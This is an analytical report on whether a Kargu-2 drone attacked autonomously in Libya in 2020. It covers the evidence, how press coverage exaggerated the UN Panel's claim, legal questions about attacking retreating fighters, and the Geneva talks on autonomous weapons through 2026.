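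Guleryuz's denial clearly rules out a search. Taken literally, it also means that no Kargu-2 could finish an attack without a working link, because the operator must be able to cancel until the last moment. That is hard to reconcile with STM's advertising, which mentions coordinates and "fire-and-forget", so he was more likely describing how crews are supposed to use the drone.

STM also uses "man-in-the-loop" broadly. Its 2021 brochure applies the term to BOYGA, a drone that drops mortar rounds, because it follows a target that the user has selected on the screen. By that standard, a Kargu-2 that locked on to a truck selected by its operator, lost its link and struck anyway would still have had a human in the loop. It would also have attacked without data connectivity, as the Panel wrote. The Panel and the company may have been describing the same function, in which case they disagree only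 about "find".

Sari (2026) quotes a recent description of lethal autonomous weapons by the chair of the Geneva talks, which covers systems that "can identify, select, and engage a target" without intervention by a human operator. Because this description is based on what a weapon can do, the Panel could have been right to call the Kargu-2 a lethal autonomous weapons system even if an operator chose every target in Libya.

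### Did it happen?

Kallenborn is the best-known defender of the view that the Kargu-2 probably did attack without an operator. He told The New York Times that the drone was clearly used in the conflict, but that it was unclear whether it had selected a target autonomously or harmed anyone in doing so. In his view, the Panel's report "heavily implies, but does not state" that it did both. He bases his case on the Panel's description of the drone's programming and on STM's advertising of onboard machine learning. If a drone can recognise people and vehicles, and its crew has set it to attack without a data link, it is natural to conclude that the software chose the target.

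McDonald, the war studies lecturer, thought it "sensible to say" that the Kargu-2 can be used autonomously, "but we don't necessarily know if it was." Ulrike Franke of the European Council on Foreign Relations made a similar point to The New York Times, adding that several manufacturers claim their loitering munitions can act autonomously.

McDonald's argument is stronger, because Kallenborn's inference overlooks lock-on. A drone following a truck that an operator has marked also uses image recognition and needs no link to the operator at the end of the attack. The suggestion that the drone harmed someone is weaker still, because the Panel's only sentence on casualties in this passage is about air defence systems.

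Haftar's opponents had a good military reason to prepare for losing the radio link to their drones. The UN Panel of Experts on Libya lists an anti-drone gun among the equipment that reached Haftar's forces, identified on 20 March 2020, a week before the offensive began. Such guns usually jam a drone's radio signals. This makes the Panel's statement about the programming more believable, but it doesn't make it more likely that the drone searched for targets itself, because a drone sent to preset coordinates or already locked on to a target can also attack without a radio link.

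UNIDIR's commentary places the Kargu-2 in a grey zone and advises against spending time on which side of the line it falls. According to the commentary, the drones "in all likelihood" had some ability to identify moving objects in video, and perhaps to tell people from cars and buildings. They probably could not prioritize targets, carry out complex tactics or apply the laws of war. The commentary also treats programming as a form of human control, since the operators had set the drones up for the mission even if they didn't steer them.

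The technical guess is plausible, but if programming counted as enough human control, hardly any weapon would be autonomous. Somebody programs every weapon of this kind, including the Harpy, whose crew sets the radar frequencies before launch. The usual definition depends on what happens after activation, and a drone that picks one truck out of thirty kilometres of traffic meets it even if it understands nothing about tactics or law. Programming matters more for deciding who is responsible for the strike.

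Some experts treated it as settled that the Kargu-2 could attack without an operator. *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone*, published by the Lieber Institute, a research centre at the US military academy at West Point, describes a weapon "capable of selecting and engaging human targets" by machine-learning classification. This description closely matches STM's old sales text and is only as reliable as that text.

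### Who had a reason to exaggerate?

STM had commercial reasons for both of its descriptions. Before the report, advertising artificial intelligence helped it sell the drone. Afterwards, a reputation for uncontrolled killing could have put buyers off, and STM published its firmest assurance of human control in the press release that announced its first export. Bode and Watts warn that much of the public information about loitering munitions comes from a few sources, often linked to the manufacturers. According to UNIDIR's commentary, contractors' boasts about artificial intelligence and denials by those who use the weapons both deserve little trust. STM had little to gain from inventing a dull function such as flying to coordinates, so that claim is fairly credible, but its claims about recognising faces deserve much more doubt.

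The Turkish government had the same interest in exports, and the Panel had just found it in breach of the arms embargo. Admitting that its drones had chosen their own targets would have caused a second scandal, so Demir's denial of autonomous use is weak evidence. His remark that the technology was available is stronger evidence, because it didn't help his case.

The motives of the Panel's confidential sources are harder to judge, because the sources are anonymous and may not have spoken about the programming at all. An officer on Haftar's side might have preferred to blame a defeat on unstoppable machines, and someone on the government side might have wanted to boast. Either could have been repeating STM's brochure in good faith. What the sources could have known matters more than their motives. A fighter on the road could have seen a quadcopter dive at a truck, but only the crew, or whoever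 set up the drone for them, would have known whether a person had chosen that truck.

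## How did the claim spread, and what did it change in the autonomous-weapons debate?

For about two months after the Panel's report came out in March 2021, the press paid little attention to its passage on autonomous weapons. By early June, news sites around the world were reporting that a drone might have killed people on its own. Most reporters included a qualifier such as "may" or "if confirmed", but they tended to put it further down in the story than the claim, and some writers left it out.

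### From "quite possibly" to "all on its own"

The first articles were cautious. Zachary Kallenborn answered the title question of his Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article, *Was a flying killer robot used in Libya?* (2021), with "Quite possibly". New Scientist ran a story the same month headlined "Drones may have attacked humans fully autonomously for the first time". According to The Verge's *Have autonomous robots started killing in war?*, that story brought the passage to the mainstream press, and it treated both whether the drones had acted autonomously and whether they had killed anyone as uncertain.

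Axios' *The age of killer robots may have already begun*, from 29 May, opens by stating that a drone able to select its own targets "attacked soldiers" in Libya, and adds "If confirmed" in the next sentence. The reporter shortened the Panel's "hunted down and remotely engaged" to "hunted down and ... engaged", removing "remotely", the word that best fits a human operator. Axios also said the Panel had implied that soldiers probably died, but the Panel's only remark about casualties in the passage concerned air defence systems.

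Gizmodo Australia wrote that the drone had gone after people "without its handlers' say-so". The Independent's *Military drones may have attacked humans for first time* used a similar phrase, "without being instructed to". But the Panel had written that the weapons "were programmed to attack", so somebody had given them instructions, though nobody knew how specific those instructions were.

On 31 May the defence site Military Africa reported as fact that the drone had "hunted down" and killed "a human target" (Lionel, 2021, *World in shock as "killer drone" hunts and kill on its own*). The Panel had described attacks on convoys and retreating forces but did not mention an individual victim.

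The American public radio network NPR published its story on 1 June. The web address of the copy at Connecticut Public (2021) suggests that the original headline was about a "first battlefield killing", but the reporter wrote in the second paragraph that the Panel had not explicitly reported any deaths. The headline of another station's copy, KPBS's *A Military Drone With A Mind Of Its Own*, mentions only use in combat.

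The technology site CNET quoted the Panel's sentence without the words "the unmanned combat aerial vehicles or" and with no ellipsis to mark the gap, at least in the version that survives in Slashdot's *Autonomous Drone Attacked Soldiers in Libya All on Its Own*. The omission changed the sentence to mean that autonomous weapons carried out every attack it described. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots made the same cut in its response to the news.

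On 3 June, The New York Times and The Verge published more sceptical stories. The New York Times reported that the Panel had not said whether anyone was hurt, and quoted experts who doubted that the case was important. The Verge criticised other outlets for losing New Scientist's nuance, though its own reporter misread the sentence about "significant casualties". The New York Times also added a detail, that the fighters "ran away from rocket attacks". The Panel had listed rocket launchers among the weapons that supported the offensive, but had not written that anyone was fleeing rockets when the drones came.

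Reporters made small additions like this because they needed an event to describe, and the Panel had given them a summary of a campaign that lasted months. NPR wrote of a "March 2020 skirmish" and The New York Times of "a battle". Even UNIDIR published a commentary in which the drones struck "a column" of retreating troops. The Panel had not mentioned a column or given a date for the attacks.

The headlines also made the source sound more authoritative than it was. NPR and The New York Times both ended theirs with "U.N. Says", but six independent experts wrote the report, and the United Nations declined to comment on it when the Times asked.

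### How the doubts disappeared

George Mason University, where Kallenborn was a policy fellow, published a release that contradicts itself. *Autonomous weapons aren’t science fiction* begins with "A drone that autonomously attacked soldiers" but later quotes Kallenborn as saying, "We don't know if the weapon was used autonomously to attack people". In The Daily Star's *New era of robot war may be underway unnoticed*, a columnist wrote that the Panel had said the drones had been in "autonomous mode" and needed no further human intervention. The Panel used neither expression in the passage.

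The story then entered reference works. *Incident 121* is the Libya entry in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harm linked to artificial intelligence. The editors used the words "allegedly" and "alleged", but the allegation they recorded, that a system "harmed Libyan soldiers", goes beyond anything the Panel wrote about the Kargu-2. They also copied the detail about fighters running from rockets. The entry is based on four press articles, including those by NPR and The New York Times, but not on the Panel's report. Anyone who uses the database to count attacks by autonomous weapons will therefore be relying on the press account of what happened in Libya.

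New Scientist's *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (June 2026) reports a Ukrainian test from two years earlier. The headline implies that the magazine did not count the Libya case, which it had helped to make famous.

Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) describes a claim by Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone developer, that a swarm of ten drones near the town of Chasiv Yar cut their radio links, searched for targets with onboard software and killed Russian soldiers. The government in Kyiv has not confirmed it.

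This claim is more specific than the Panel's. It includes a place, a number of drones, a named source and, most importantly, a statement that the drones did the searching. But it depends on one man who works in the industry that makes such weapons.

### Was it the first of anything?

Ulrike Franke of the European Council on Foreign Relations asked on Twitter in 2021, "how is this the first time of anything?" She pointed out that armies had been using loitering munitions for years, most notably in the war between Armenia and Azerbaijan over Nagorno-Karabakh. In her view, the only new thing was that a UN report had called them lethal autonomous weapons systems.

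The best example for her view is the Harpy, a radar-hunting weapon from the 1980s that its manufacturer advertises as "an autonomous weapon". The Harpy qualifies if the term covers any machine that attacks combatants without human oversight, but The Verge observed that a landmine would too. Jack McDonald, the war studies lecturer, told the site that people had long argued about these terms, partly because the line between "automated" and "autonomous" had moved over the decades.

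Kallenborn replied that the key issue is how the weapon recognises its target. He told The Verge that the Harpy looks for radar signals, and a child in the street does not carry a powerful radar, but a drone that looks for people in camera images could mistake the child for a soldier. He added that the image recognition of the time was brittle, and cited a study in which changing a single pixel had altered how the software classified the image.

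His distinction holds even when the software works well. A powerful air defence radar is military equipment almost by definition, so a weapon that correctly detects one has nearly always found a lawful target. Correctly detecting a person doesn't show whether that person may lawfully be attacked. Better cameras and software would reduce errors such as mistaking a rake for a rifle, but even a correctly identified rifle doesn't make its owner a lawful target, because the owner may be a farmer.

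Still, Kallenborn's argument concerns what the Kargu-2 could do according to its manufacturer. Franke objected to calling Libya a historic event, and whether it was one depends on what the drones did there. She was right that the Panel hadn't shown anything new. But if the drones did search for people by camera and attack them, the Harpy would be a poor precedent.

Others thought the argument about definitions was a distraction. Elke Schwarz, a political theorist at Queen Mary University of London, called such debates "slippery and political" and wanted to look at what each system does. James Dawes of Macalester College told The New York Times that misidentified targets were "the least of our worries" compared with an arms race in autonomous weapons. UNIDIR's commentary predicts that the first users will be armies and groups willing to try very imperfect weapons, since rich states tend to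 avoid that risk. Libya in 2020 fits this prediction well, whether or not the drones were operating autonomously.

### Retreating fighters and the laws of war

Hitoshi Nasu, a law professor at the University of Exeter, thought the press was asking the wrong question. In a Lieber Institute article of 10 June 2021, he argued that whether this was the first time a robot had killed someone mattered little from a humanitarian point of view. He wanted to know whether the drone could operate within the laws of war and whether its users had employed it lawfully. The Panel had recorded many violations in Libya but had not accused anyone of using the Kargu-2 illegally.

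An attacker must distinguish fighters from civilians, do everything feasible to verify the target, and call off the attack if the target turns out not to be military. Nasu wrote that software could learn to recognise uniforms and weapons, but that many fighters in a civil war wear civilian clothes. He thought commanders could almost entirely avoid this problem by releasing the drone only where they expected no civilians and had taken all feasible precautions to make sure there were none. They would then have made the legal judgement in advance, and no human would need to approve each strike.

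That would be difficult on a public road, and harder still for a force that was advancing quickly. It would also solve only part of the problem, because the law allows attacks on retreating fighters but forbids them on anyone who is surrendering or is defenceless because of wounds or sickness. Even a commander who has checked whether civilians live along a road cannot know beforehand which of the fighters on it will surrender when they see the drone.

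Nasu acknowledged this difficulty and applied it to Libya. A camera may not reveal that a man is unconscious or has internal injuries. Software could treat a dropped weapon as a sign of surrender, but some people are too badly hurt to drop theirs. He wrote that commanders who use such a drone knowing that it cannot spare these people may in effect be ordering that no quarter be given, which is itself a war crime.

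Whether the Kargu-2 was used in this way depends on whether an operator was watching the video during the attack, which is not known. An operator who was watching could have seen raised hands and broken off the attack, but nobody could have done so if the link had failed after lock-on or the drone had been searching by itself.

The Red Cross teaching case addresses the same issue. Rešlová writes that an autonomous weapon "might have been deployed" against fleeing fighters in Libya, raising concerns about whether the deployment was lawful. The casebook warns students that the facts in its texts "may not always be proven".

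She pairs the case with a 2013 report by Christof Heyns, then the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, who set out both sides of the argument. Some people thought robots could never comply with the laws of war. Others answered that robots should be compared with human soldiers, who often don't comply either, and that there might even be a duty to use robots if they did better. Nasu leaned towards the second group. He left it to critics to explain why a drone that picks out fighters should be less humane than artillery that hits everyone in an area.

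### Libya in the Geneva talks

Diplomats were discussing autonomous weapons long before the Kargu-2 became famous. Their talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a framework treaty with separate protocols for particular weapons, such as blinding lasers. At the convention's Fifth Review Conference in 2016, states set up the expert group that conducts the talks, as they recall in the United Nations' *Final report* (2025).

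The group resumed its work in August 2021, two months after the publicity. On 3 August the International Committee of the Red Cross asked it for new, legally binding rules in three parts, according to the statement that Rešlová reprints:

- a ban on autonomous weapons whose effects their users cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain
- a ban on autonomous weapons that target people
- limits on all the others, covering the types of target, the area, the duration and the presence of civilians, with human supervision and the ability to intervene and switch the weapon off

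This proposal could resolve the dispute about the Harpy. The Red Cross counted any weapon as autonomous if it is triggered by something in its surroundings that matches a "target profile", a general description of a type of target. The Harpy meets that definition, but it could remain legal within limits because it attacks radars. A Kargu-2 that searched for people would be illegal. One that searched only for military trucks might be allowed, but without a data link its users would have trouble meeting the requirement to intervene in time.

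The Red Cross's statement suggests that the proposal was not a response to the Libyan case, although the proposal fits that case very well. The abridged text that Rešlová reprints does not mention Libya. In it, the Red Cross told the delegates that armies mostly used autonomous weapons against certain military objects, away from civilians and "with close human supervision". An organisation that accepted the press's account of Libya would hardly have described current practice this way without mentioning an exception.

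Campaigners and researchers used the case openly. Stop Killer Robots responded to the news with a statement, and Mary Wareham of Human Rights Watch, a founding coordinator of the campaign, told The New York Times that states must negotiate a treaty. Schwarz called it "a great time to mobilize the international community". In a commentary, UNIDIR urged diplomats to study Libya before the convention's review conference that December, because the case showed how hard it would be to verify any rule that depended on whether a weapon was autonomous.

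These people cited Libya in support of views they already held, and their statements do not show that any government changed its position. Not everyone who took the case seriously wanted a ban. Problems with definitions kept Kallenborn from supporting a broad one, and Nasu doubted that a treaty driven by fear of a new technology would last. Kallenborn told George Mason University that the media attention was significant even though Libya was not "a particularly spectacular or even clear example" of autonomous weapons in use.

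### "Elaborate" instead of "negotiate"

In November 2023 the parties to the convention told the expert group to formulate elements of an "instrument", without deciding whether it would be binding. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) reports that the Dutch chair then drafted a text and revised it from session to session. By September 2025, 42 countries considered it a sufficient basis for negotiations, and a year later more than 70 did. All this happened well after the publicity about Libya, so the dates alone give no reason to credit the Kargu-2. By then the war in Ukraine had also given diplomats newer and better-documented drones to worry about.

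On 4 September 2026 the group adopted its report by consensus. The report describes lethal autonomous weapons by what they can do, so diplomats could classify the Kargu-2 without knowing what it did in Libya. They would still need to know what it did there to judge whether someone had broken a rule about its use.

In *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), Aurel Sari warns that the description may now be too wide. Earlier drafts covered only components functionally integrated with the weapon. The final text requires only that they operate together, so a distant sensor might count as part of an autonomous weapon because it *could* supply data for an attack.

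The next step was to decide what to do with the text. Løvold (2026), in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*, reported that Peru's ambassador had suggested 15 days of negotiations in each of the next two years, leading to a draft protocol in 2028. On 29 October, 163 countries voted for a UN resolution on autonomous weapons. During the review conference in November, Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favour of binding rules (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*).

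But the CCW decides by consensus, so a single state can block a majority. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the proposal shrank during the last night. A "protocol" became an instrument with "binding and non-binding elements". At about two in the morning on 21 November, the text on the screen was still a mandate to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. By 3:30, "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and "including prohibitions and restrictions" was gone.

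Løvold clearly wanted a treaty and called the result a failure. CNA's report on the same decision has a much more hopeful headline, *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026), but its summary calls the agreement watered-down and attributes this to opposition from the United States, Russia and Israel. *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) gives a description closer to the middle. States agreed for the first time to develop an instrument, but left open whether it will be binding.

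Libya does not come up in Løvold's account of the conference. Stop Killer Robots said there that autonomous weapons technology "is being deployed on the battlefield", and it no longer needed a disputed case from 2020 to support that claim. The delegates argued over verbs and legal status, and any one of them can still veto the instrument when it is finished.
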